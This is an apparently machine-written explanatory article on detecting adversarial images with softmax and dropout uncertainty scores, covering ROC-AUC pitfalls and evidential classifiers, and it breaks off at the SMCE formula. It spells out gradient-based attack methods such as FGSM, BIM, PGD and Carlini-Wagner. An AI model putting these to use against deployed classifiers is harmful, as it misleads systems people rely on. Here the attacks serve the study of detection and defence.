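# Detecting adversarial images with softmax uncertainty, and when surprise measures miss them

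## Adversarial images and the two kinds of warning score

An adversarial image is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts images into classes, mislabels it. The unaltered original from the test data is called the clean image, and a person often cannot tell the two apart. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named such inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after producing them for every network they studied. The finding matters most where a wrong label does damage. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that misreads a slightly altered stop sign and drives on.

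Researchers first tried to build classifiers that label adversarial images correctly. This proved hard, so many turned to detecting and rejecting the images instead, as Carlini and Wagner describe in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Such a detector computes a warning score for each image and flags the image when the score passes a threshold. The two main kinds of score are uncertainty scores, which are computed from the network's output probabilities, and surprise scores, which compare the network's internal activations with those its training images produced.

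### From pixels to a label

The example for both families is a handwritten 7 and the network that reads it. The 7 comes from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) trained the network on these images in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the network receives 784 numbers, each an intensity between 0 and 1.

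These numbers pass through layers of neurons. A neuron is a small computing unit that takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function. In this network the function replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Four convolutional layers come first, in which each neuron draws only on a small patch of the layer before, and two pooling steps shrink the grid along the way. Two layers of 200 neurons follow. The 200 activations in the second of them form a vector, and that vector is the image's activation trace in that layer. (A trace can also cover several layers, or the whole network.)

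A final weighted sum turns the 200 activations into ten numbers called logits, one for each digit, which can take any value. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total to give the softmax output. With only three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax output would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The values always lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one, so people read them as probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that a network is right nine times in ten when it outputs 0.9. The label is the class with the largest value.

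A loss function measures how badly the network does on a training image, usually as minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. Carlini and Wagner's trained network labelled 99.5% of MNIST test images correctly.

Two other collections recur in the experiments. Fashion-MNIST has the same format and size as MNIST but shows ten kinds of clothing and accessories. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as truck and airplane. It is much harder to classify, and the CIFAR-10 network in the same 2016 paper reached only 80% accuracy.

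### How attackers alter an image

Random noise does much less harm to a classifier than adversarial changes of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still labelled about half of them correctly. On one small network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the training images, while adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 made the network mislabel every one.

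Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this as the combined effect of many small changes. Suppose a neuron takes a weighted sum of *n* pixels, and the weights have average size *m*. If an attacker shifts every pixel by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε*mn*. With 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.1 and ε at 0.01, the sum grows by 0.78, although no pixel changes by more than a hundredth of its range. Random noise mostly cancels out in the same sum.

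The weakness does not depend on faulty training either. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied untrained two-class convolutional networks with random weights. They proved that, for a given input, one short step along the gradient flips the label with probability at least 0.95. Relative to the image, the step is on the order of one over the square root of the number of input values. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, limits on their width and a smooth activation function, so it does not apply directly to every trained network.

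Nearly all the attacks in the later experiments use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. An attacker uses this gradient to adjust the image while keeping the model's weights fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights. The size of the change to the image can be measured in different ways. The L0 distance counts the altered pixels, the L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel.

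The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step. It moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here *x* is the clean image, *y* its correct label, *J* the loss and ∇ₓ*J* the gradient of the loss with respect to *x*. The method is quick and crude, and a single step can move the image well past the point where the label changes. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 97.6%.

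In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which replaces the single step with many small ones and clips the pixels after each step so that none differs from its original value by more than ε. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) split BIM into two versions, and the difference matters for detection. BIM-A stops at the first wrong label, while BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps and continues long after the label has changed. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change was 0.48 for BIM-A and 2.14 for BIM-B.

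Projected gradient descent (PGD) is similar to BIM-B. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from many random starting points within the permitted distance of the clean image. Whenever a step took the image outside that distance, they moved it back within it.

Other attacks try to keep the change small. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from Papernot and colleagues, ranks pixels by their influence on a wrong class that the attacker has chosen, then alters the most influential ones until the network outputs that class. On MNIST it succeeded 97.1% of the time and altered about 4% of the pixels on average. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest L2 change that gives the image any other label. It treats the network as if it were linear near the current image, steps to the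 nearest point where another class would score as high as the original one, and repeats until the label changes. It also enlarges the total change by 2% to push the image past the boundary between the classes.

The 2016 Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the sum of the distance from the clean image and a penalty that falls as the target class's logit rises above all the others. The setting κ fixes how large this margin should become. At κ = 0, the target logit only just exceeds the others, and at higher values the model assigns the wrong class a higher probability.

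The important difference between these attacks is where they stop. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two most probable classes tie. DeepFool, BIM-A and Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 are minimal attacks, which stop at or just past this boundary. BIM-B and Carlini-Wagner with a large κ are high-confidence attacks, which continue until the wrong class has high probability. PGD is usually a high-confidence attack too, because it keeps raising the loss as far as its distance limit allows. FGSM can behave like either kind, depending on ε and the image.

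An attack can also fail to fool the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues called every image that their methods produced "adversarial", whether or not the classifier got it wrong, and others have used similar definitions. In Feinman and colleagues' experiments, the network still correctly labelled 5.9% of the FGSM images from MNIST and 7.0% of those from CIFAR-10. Under this definition, failing to flag such an image counts as a detection error, even though the network classified it correctly.

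### Two places to look for a warning

An uncertainty score uses only the network's output. If the softmax output is 0.51 for one class and 0.48 for another, the image lies near a decision boundary, which is where a minimal attack leaves its images. Some uncertainty scores use the softmax output from a single run, while others measure how much the probabilities vary when the image is run through the network many times with random neurons switched off.

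A surprise score uses the activation trace. The network may confidently label the altered 7 as a 2, but the activations behind that label may look little like those of the 2s in the training data. Computing the score requires a record of the training traces and a way to measure distance or rarity among them. Feinman and colleagues computed a score of each kind, expecting each to catch images that the other missed.

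They wrote as security researchers who wanted to detect attacks. The other community came from software testing. Engineers have long judged a set of tests by how much of a program's code it runs, but a neural network's behaviour depends far more on its weights than on its code. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, surveyed 144 papers on testing machine learning systems and found that 85% of the work in the field had appeared since 2016. One practical problem in this field is that a team may have many unlabelled images but only enough money to have people label some of them, so it wants to pick those most likely to expose errors.

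Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed using surprise relative to the training data to guide the choice of test images. They did not simply want the most surprising images, since a traffic sign would be surprising relative to animal photographs but would be a poor test of an animal classifier. They used adversarial images partly to check the score, reasoning that these images should score high if it measured surprise properly.

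### Three targets and one measure

With two communities at work, the same scores have served three different targets, and studies often mix them.

One goal is to tell adversarial images from clean ones. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier to do this using the surprise values of 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images, then tested it on 9,000 more of each.

Detecting wrong predictions is a different task from detecting adversarial images, and it is the one that matters to a team choosing images to label. Networks make many mistakes on clean images too. Kim and colleagues also sorted the clean test images by surprise and found that accuracy fell as they included more surprising ones. In *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) looked for misclassified images in real data alone and in a mix of real and adversarial data, where the misclassified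 and adversarial images overlap.

The remaining goal is to spot unfamiliar inputs, which belong to none of the classes the network knows. An example is a picture of a coat given to a digit classifier. The picture isn't an attack, but no label from 0 to 9 would be right. The network may still give a confident answer. Papernot and colleagues cite an image that looks like noise, built to fool a network, which the network labelled a television with high confidence.

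Whatever the target, most studies report the result as a ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of adversarial images that a detector catches against the share of clean images it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the probability that a random adversarial image has a higher warning score than a random clean one. If three adversarial images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean images score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the adversarial image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5. The ROC-AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect warning score gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that adversarial images tend to get lower warning scores than clean ones. Some measures, such as maximum probability (the largest value in the softmax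 output), indicate an adversarial image when they are low, so researchers reverse their sign before calculating the ROC-AUC.

The ROC-AUC depends on which images count as negative. Feinman and colleagues included noisy images with the clean ones, while Kim and colleagues used only clean images, so their results are not directly comparable. The ROC-AUC can also be misleading if a detector of wrong predictions is scored on how well it detects adversarial images. The CIFAR-10 network of Kim and colleagues labelled 82.27% of the clean test images correctly. A flawless detector of wrong predictions would give 1 to every mistake and 0 to everything else. If every attack succeeded, each adversarial image would outrank the 82.27% of clean images that the network got right and tie with the other 17.73%. Ties count half, so the ROC-AUC for telling adversarial from clean images would be 0.8227 + 0.5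 × 0.1773, or about 0.91. The flawless detector would therefore score lower than one that reached 0.95 by ignoring the network's ordinary mistakes.

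## Uncertainty scores from a single softmax output

A ten-class network returns ten probabilities, but a detector needs one number to compare with a threshold. Five formulas can each turn the softmax output into such a number. They require only one ordinary run of the network and no access to the training data, so they add almost no computation.

### The five scores

Maximum probability is the probability that the network gives to the label it predicts. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, describe it as the most popular measure of a classifier's confidence. Its theoretical justification is that if the softmax output matched the true class probabilities, no other score would be better for deciding which predictions to reject as likely errors.

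The margin is the gap between the two largest probabilities. Softmax entropy, the Gini score and class variance use all the probabilities. The table gives the formulas for a network with *C* classes and the value of each score when the softmax output is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| Score | Formula | Example | Range | When the network is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | largest *p* | 0.60 | 1/*C* to 1 | low |
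| Margin | largest *p* − second largest *p* | 0.30 | 0 to 1 | low |
| Softmax entropy | −Σ *p* ln *p* | 0.90 | 0 to ln *C* | high |
| Gini score | 1 − Σ *p*² | 0.54 | 0 to 1 − 1/*C* | high |
| Class variance | (1/*C*) Σ (*p* − 1/*C*)² | 0.042 | 0 to (*C* − 1)/*C*² | low |

Entropy with the natural logarithm comes in units called nats, and a ten-class network can reach at most ln 10, or about 2.30.

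Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed the Gini score for choosing which test images to label first. The score is the probability that two classes drawn independently from the softmax distribution differ. It is 0.5 for an output of (0.5, 0.5) and 0.18 for (0.9, 0.1). Feng and colleagues proved that it peaks only when all classes are equally probable. Entropy has the same property, and they considered the two almost equivalent, but they preferred the Gini score because it needs no logarithms.

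A high score on any of these scales describes the network's output, and the image may still be clear. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) inspected the 300 MNIST test images with the highest softmax entropy by hand and judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. Some of the others were not valid digits, and some were ordinary digits for which the network's output was uncertain.

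### Class variance and the Gini score are the same ranking

The probabilities sum to one, so their mean is always 1/*C*. A variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which here gives:

class variance = (1/*C*) Σ *p*² − 1/*C*²

Multiplying by *C* and rearranging gives Σ *p*² = 1/*C* + *C* × class variance. Substituting this into the Gini formula gives:

Gini score = 1 − 1/*C* − *C* × class variance

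For the output in the table, the Gini score is 1 − 1/3 − 3 × 0.0422, or 0.54. Since *C* is fixed for any one network, this score falls linearly as class variance rises. Once the sign of one is reversed, the two scores rank images identically and have the same ROC-AUC, so a study gains nothing by testing both.

The word "variance" also has a second meaning in this field. Ma and colleagues used dropout variance, which measures how much each class's probability changes over repeated passes with random neurons switched off. High dropout variance means that the network is unsure, whereas high class variance means that it is confident. A network that outputs (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) on every pass has almost no class variance because it is unsure, and no dropout variance because its output is steady. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) calls the version with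 repeated passes "softmax variance", which is easy to mistake for class variance. Using a score in the wrong direction turns a ROC-AUC of 0.9 into 0.1.

### When the scores disagree

With two classes, all five scores rank any set of images in the same order from least to most certain. If the larger probability is *p*, the smaller is 1 − *p*, so every score depends only on *p*. The margin is 2*p* − 1, the Gini score is 2*p*(1 − *p*), and class variance is (*p* − ½)². As *p* rises from 0.5 to 1, maximum probability, the margin and class variance rise, while entropy and the Gini score fall.

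With three classes, these scores can disagree about which output is less certain. The output (0.50, 0.50, 0) is less certain than (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) by maximum probability (0.50 against 0.55) and by margin (0 against 0.325), but more certain by entropy (about 0.69 against 1.00 nats) and by Gini score (0.50 against about 0.60). Entropy and the Gini score usually agree, but (0.68, 0.16, 0.16) has a higher entropy than (0.50, 0.50, 0), at about 0.85 nats, and a slightly lower Gini score, at about 0.49.

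Minimal attacks leave an image close to a tie between the top two classes. The margin is then close to zero, however much probability the other classes hold, and the maximum probability cannot be much above 0.5. Entropy can still be fairly low. In a ten-class network, an adversarial image exactly on the boundary, with probability 0.5 on each of two classes, has an entropy of 0.69 nats, less than a third of the maximum. A clean image with 0.80 on one class and the remaining 0.20 spread evenly over the other nine has an entropy of 0.94 nats, so it looks more suspicious by entropy than the adversarial image.

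### Saturation near 1

Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the largest probability quickly approaches 1 as the top logit's lead grows, an effect called saturation. If the top logit leads each of the other nine by 5, the maximum probability is about 0.94. A lead of 10 gives 0.9996, and a lead of 20 gives 0.99999998.

Saturation does not harm a ranking in exact arithmetic. An adversarial image with a maximum probability of 0.98 still stands out if nearly all clean images score above 0.999. Goodfellow and colleagues measured high confidence on mislabelled FGSM images, but whether maximum probability could catch those images also depends on how high the clean images score.

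In the common 32-bit number format, the largest value below 1 is about 0.99999994, so logit leads of 20 and 30 both round to a maximum probability of exactly 1. Images tied this way can't be ranked by that score. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, list low-precision outputs as one source of such ties. The Gini score has the same problem, since it subtracts a number very close to 1 from 1. Entropy is less affected because the format stores very small probabilities more accurately than numbers very close to 1. Adding up the probabilities of the losing classes directly, or using the gap between the top two logits, also helps.

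### Calibration and temperature

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of images. Suppose one bin has 80 images with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and another has 20 images with a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.45. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.07.

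A detector that only needs to rank images may gain nothing from better calibration. If a correction lowers every confidence value but keeps them in the same order, the ROC-AUC doesn't change. Histogram binning, another correction, gives every image in a confidence bin the same value, which creates ties. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that binning lowered the ROC-AUC for detecting wrong predictions.

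Temperature scaling, the most common correction, divides every logit by the same positive number *T* before the softmax step. Developers usually choose *T* to minimise the loss on labelled images held out of training. A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even and a *T* below 1 makes them more extreme, but the predicted label never changes. With two classes, the ranking of images by maximum probability doesn't change either, because that probability depends only on the gap between the two logits divided by *T*.

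With three or more classes, changing the temperature *T* can change which of two images has the higher maximum probability. Rabanser and Papernot compare an image with logits (−2, −3, −3) to one with logits (0, −0.1, −3). At *T* = 1 the first has the higher maximum probability, 0.576 against 0.512, but at *T* = 3 the second does, 0.428 against 0.411. In the first image, both lower logits are 1 below the top logit. In the second, one is 0.1 below and the other is 3 below. At low temperatures the logit closest to the top matters most, which lowers the second image's maximum probability relative to the first's. At high temperatures the more distant logits matter more, and the second image's maximum probability is higher because its third logit is so far below the top.

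If the gap between the top logit and the logit at each lower rank is larger for an adversarial image than for a clean one, the adversarial image has the higher maximum softmax probability at every temperature, so no choice of *T* will make it score as the more uncertain of the two. High-confidence attacks aim to produce such gaps.

Temperature tends to have little effect on ordinary images. When Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed how well confidence separated right from wrong predictions. It can still make scores hard to compare. As *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) points out, rescaling the logits can make the reported result for the same softmax score better or worse without changing accuracy. Researchers should therefore state whether they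 scaled the logits first.

Rescaling each image's logits by a different amount can change much more. Cattelan and Silva subtracted the mean from each image's logits, divided them by a measure of their overall size, and used the largest result as the confidence score. They tried this and other methods on 84 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not reach a 2% error rate by rejecting images with low maximum probability, however many it rejected. After they tuned its confidence score, it reached that rate while accepting 55.3% of the images. However, they were testing how well the scores detect ordinary mistakes, and an attacker who knows the new score could try to fool it too.

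### Evidential classifiers

A softmax output of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) could mean that the network has found strong but conflicting evidence for two classes, or little evidence for any class. None of the five scores can distinguish these cases, because all of them are computed from the same three numbers. Evidential classifiers try to distinguish them, also in a single pass.

Such a network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities. If *C* is the number of classes and *S* is the sum of the parameters, the expected probability of a class is its α divided by *S*, and the uncertainty is *u* = *C*/*S*, which equals 1 when there is no evidence.

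Evidence of (1, 1, 0) gives parameters of (2, 2, 1), expected probabilities of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and an uncertainty *u* of 3/5, or 0.6. Evidence of (39, 39, 19) gives the same expected probabilities but an uncertainty of 0.03, because the total evidence is much greater. *u* may not rise on adversarial images, because the network also computes its evidence from the image, and an attacker can alter the image to raise that evidence.

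Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, a preprint from June 2026, built a detector around an evidential classifier. They tested it on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small colour photographs. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used patch attacks, which alter one small region; geometric attacks, which rotate, shift or warp the image; and functional attacks, which change features such as texture. They reported an average entropy of 0.23 on clean images, against much higher values on every attack:

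| Images | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.23 |
| FGSM | 1.12 |
| Patch | 1.33 |
| Geometric | 1.38 |
| Functional | 1.41 |
| PGD | 1.45 |

The entropies in the table measure how unsure AEGIS's evidential classifier is when it sorts images into six categories, clean and five types of attack. They do not show that an image classifier's own softmax entropy rises under attack. Their maximum is ln 6, or about 1.79, and a detector that confidently recognised every PGD image would have a low entropy on PGD. In AEGIS, another network first sorts images into the same six categories. The system then makes ten altered copies of each image, for example by flipping, blurring or compressing it, and runs them through an ordinary classifier. From the results it computes five numbers, which cover how often the label changes, how far the copies disagree, how similar their activations are at two depths,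 and their average softmax entropy. The evidential classifier receives only these five numbers.

The reported numbers are also inconsistent. For PGD, Boughdiri and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.0% and a calibration error of 6.1%, which together imply an average confidence of at least 0.87. But an average entropy of 1.45 over six categories limits average confidence to about 0.53. If these figures describe the same six-way output, they cannot all be correct. In another test, on a mix of PGD and geometric changes, they report an entropy of 1.48 and describe it as 0.91 higher than on known attacks, although the known attacks in the table average more than 1.3. They also state that the evidential classifier was trained only on clean images, so it is unclear how it learned to name five kinds of attack.

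Boughdiri and colleagues tested the evidential part by replacing it with a softmax classifier. The ROC-AUC for telling clean from adversarial images fell from 0.921 to 0.858, a larger drop than removing any other single component caused. This is the most direct evidence for using evidential outputs, but it applies only to this system and to attacks aimed at the image classifier. The researchers report no attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector.

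## Uncertainty scores from repeated passes

A softmax output of (0.55, 0.45) does not show whether the network would give a similar answer if training had produced slightly different weights. To find out, a detector can alter the network or the image, run the classifier again, and measure how much the output changes. Monte Carlo dropout alters the network, and a 2025 method alters the image by covering parts of it.

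### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique. It switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them, and developers normally turn it off when training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

1. Choose the layers in which dropout stays on, and the dropout rate, which is the probability of switching off any one neuron in them.
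2. Run the image through the network *k* times, with a new random selection of neurons switched off each time.
3. Record the softmax output of every pass, which gives *k* probabilities for each class.
4. Reduce all these probabilities to one score.

The theoretical case for using repeated passes comes from Bayesian statistics. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and a Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over all of them, giving more influence to settings that are more plausible given the data. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of useful size. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), Gal and Ghahramani proved that a network with dropout before every weight layer is equivalent to an approximation of a Bayesian model called the deep Gaussian process. Under this interpretation, each pass samples one plausible setting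 of the weights.

In practice, researchers follow the theory loosely. Ma and colleagues used 50 passes and a dropout rate of 0.2 on CIFAR-10, because a high rate ruins the predictions and a low one barely changes them. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses 20 passes and a single dropout layer, just before the final layer, at a rate of 0.5. According to *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the method's uncertainty estimates are less well calibrated than those of an ensemble (a group of separately trained networks), mainly because the method depends heavily on the dropout rate.

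### Summarising the passes

Ma and colleagues defined three scores. Dropout variance takes the variance of each class's probability over the passes and averages it over the classes. Weighted variance divides this by the maximum probability from an ordinary run without dropout. The KL score ignores the probabilities and counts labels. If *h* is the share of passes that give a certain label, and *C* is the number of classes, then:

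KL score = Σ *h* ln(*C* × *h*)

One uncertainty score uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the histogram of labels from repeated passes is from uniform. The score is zero when the labels split evenly over all *C* classes and ln *C* when every pass gives the same label, so a low value means that the network is unsure.

Three other quantities use entropy. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average output. Expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the separate passes. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy.

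Suppose two images go through a two-class network four times each. The first gets a probability of 0.55 for class A on every pass, and the second gets 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05. For weighted variance, we assume the ordinary run gives both images a maximum probability of 0.6. The table lists entropies in nats.

| Score | Constant 0.55 | Alternating 0.95 and 0.05 | When the network is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
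| Dropout variance | 0 | 0.2025 | high |
| Weighted variance | 0 | 0.34 | high |
| KL score | 0.69 | 0 | low |
| Predictive entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 | high |
| Expected entropy | 0.69 | 0.20 | high |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.49 | high |

The second image's probabilities all lie 0.45 from their mean of 0.5, so their variance is 0.45 squared, or 0.2025. Its average output is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but each pass is confident, with an entropy of only 0.20, a difference of 0.49. Predictive entropy is nearly the same for the two images, although the network's answer is steady for the first and changes sharply between passes for the second.

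The KL score can't detect low confidence when the label stays the same across passes. Four passes at 0.55 get the same score as four at 0.99, and all images with a steady label tie at ln *C*. Ma and colleagues also tried ranking tied images by maximum probability. Weighted variance divides the variance by the maximum probability, but four passes at 0.55 have zero variance, so their score is still zero and doesn't reflect the low confidence.

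### Uncertainty about the image and about the model

Expected entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the image itself. If a handwritten digit could be a 1 or a 7, every plausible network will give both labels substantial probability, and more training data would not change that. Mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model. It is high when there is too little training data near an image to determine the answer, so equally plausible networks give different predictions. Formally, it is the expected information gained about the weights from learning the image's label.

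Predictive entropy is the sum of mutual information and the average entropy of the individual passes. Neither term can be negative, so mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. For example, if the average output is (0.99, 0.01), predictive entropy is 0.056 nats, and mutual information can be at most that.

The accuracy of the split depends on the sample of networks used to compute it. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, point out that expected entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on an image's true ambiguity. If every dropout pass makes the same confident mistake far from the training data, both parts of the split are low.

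Dropout variance can be grouped with mutual information because both are zero when the passes agree. If every pass gives an image a probability of 0.55, for example, the variance between passes is zero, while the average probability times one minus itself is 0.2475. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) prefers mutual information on the ground that variance peaks at an average probability of 0.5 whether or not the passes agree, but that is true of the second quantity rather than the variance between passes.

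### Why dropout variance approximates mutual information

Feinman and colleagues used dropout variance to detect adversarial images without a theoretical reason for choosing it. Smith and Gal gave one in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. They replaced ln *p* in the entropy formula with *p* − 1, the first term of its Taylor series around *p* = 1. Entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, then becomes Σ *p*(1 − *p*), which equals 1 − Σ *p*², the Gini score.

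Mutual information is the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the passes. With the Gini score in place of both entropies, the ones cancel and leave:

average of Σ *p*² − Σ (average *p*)² = *C* × dropout variance

For the alternating image this gives 2 × 0.2025, or 0.405, while the true mutual information is 0.49. The match is much closer when the passes all stay near 0.5. For example, passes at 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.0200, while the true value is 0.0201.

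Variance approximates mutual information poorly when the network is nearly certain, and the two can rank inputs differently. Passes at 0.52 and 0.48 have a variance of 0.0004, while passes at 0.99 and 0.97 have a variance of only 0.0001. Yet mutual information is lower for the first pair, at 0.0008 nats, than for the second, at 0.0027 nats, because it is more sensitive to differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Such reversals seem to be uncommon on real data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), the standard deviation over dropout passes and mutual information ranked samples with a Kendall correlation of 0.85 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. However, those samples were genomic and not adversarial.

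### What Smith and Gal found in 2018

Two papers had already reported that dropout uncertainty rises under attack. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) used predictive entropy over ten passes to separate adversarial images from test images. In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017), predictive entropy and mutual information both rose with attack strength, but random noise produced very similar uncertainty.

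Smith and Gal wanted to know which measure rises on adversarial images but not on ambiguous ones. They supposed that natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images, and that adversarial images lie outside it. If so, mutual information should rise on adversarial images, while predictive entropy should also rise on clean images that fall between two classes.

They tested this on MNIST by blending pairs of digits in two ways. The first averaged the pixels, which gives two faint, overlapping digits, unlike anything in the training data. The second used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. Blending the compressed numbers gives an ambiguous shape that still looks like handwriting. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend wherever the class was unclear. Mutual information peaked for the pixel blends but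 stayed roughly constant along the autoencoder blends. The same difference appeared in the halfway blends of 3,000 random points from different classes.

They tested the detection of adversarial images on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new final layer, and used 20 passes. They made the adversarial images with BIM, a one-step fast gradient attack, and the momentum iterative method, a variant of BIM that carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. They made separate sets for the network with dropout and the network without it. The negatives were clean photographs and copies with random noise. The table gives the ROC-AUC for each score.

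| Attack | Entropy, no dropout | Predictive entropy, dropout | Mutual information, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, ε = 5 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| BIM, ε = 10 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Momentum, ε = 5 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Momentum, ε = 10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Fast gradient, ε = 5 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Fast gradient, ε = 10 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The ROC-AUC was 0.07, which means the network was more confident about the adversarial image in 93% of pairs. The maximum of the average output would have done just as badly, because it ranks images the same way when there are only two classes.

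Mutual information was the only measure that did clearly better than chance, and only against the two iterative attacks. Smith and Gal suspected that the fast gradient results were poor because about 45% of those attacks had failed to change the label. But when they removed the failed attacks, the ROC-AUC for mutual information fell to 0.50 and 0.49, so the failures did not explain the poor results.

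They also mapped where dropout's uncertainty estimates fail. Their autoencoder compressed each MNIST digit to two numbers, so they could rebuild an image from any point on a flat map and measure the network's uncertainty there. The estimates looked sensible near the training digits, but farther away they found holes, regions of meaningless images that the network labelled with high confidence. For example, it confidently labelled one smear a 2. They explained that the dropout passes are all variations on one trained network and explore only the weights near it. When they pooled the passes of several dropout networks trained from different random starting points, some of the holes disappeared.

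In a follow-up, *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) developed an attack that searches for the holes without using gradients. They also proved that an idealised Bayesian network, with perfect epistemic uncertainty and all the symmetries of the data built in, has no adversarial examples. But their definition of an adversarial example requires a confident wrong label, so it excludes the images that minimal attacks leave near a tie between two labels.

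The positive result on cats and dogs has not held up. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code behind several claims that Bayesian neural networks resist or detect attacks, including this one, and found implementation errors. The favourable results disappeared once they fixed the errors. In their own tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, detection by Bayesian uncertainty failed for Monte Carlo dropout and three other methods, even though the attacks were designed only to change the predicted label, not to evade the detector. The algebra linking variance to mutual information is still valid because it doesn't depend on those experiments.

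Mutual information isn't the best measure in general, either. Schweighofer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks and attacked one member of each. Entropy measures based on the whole ensemble detected FGSM images best, while measures of disagreement, such as mutual information, detected PGD images best. Ensembles have an advantage over dropout here, because the attacker didn't target the weights of the other nine networks.

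### Covering parts of the image

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, left the network alone and changed the image. People still recognise an object when something covers part of it. Li and colleagues argued that an adversarial image, which lies near a decision boundary, should lose its label more easily. Their sliding mask confidence entropy (SMCE) is the average softmax entropy over *n* positions of a dark square:

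SMCE = (1/*n*) Σ (−Σ *p* log₂ *p*)

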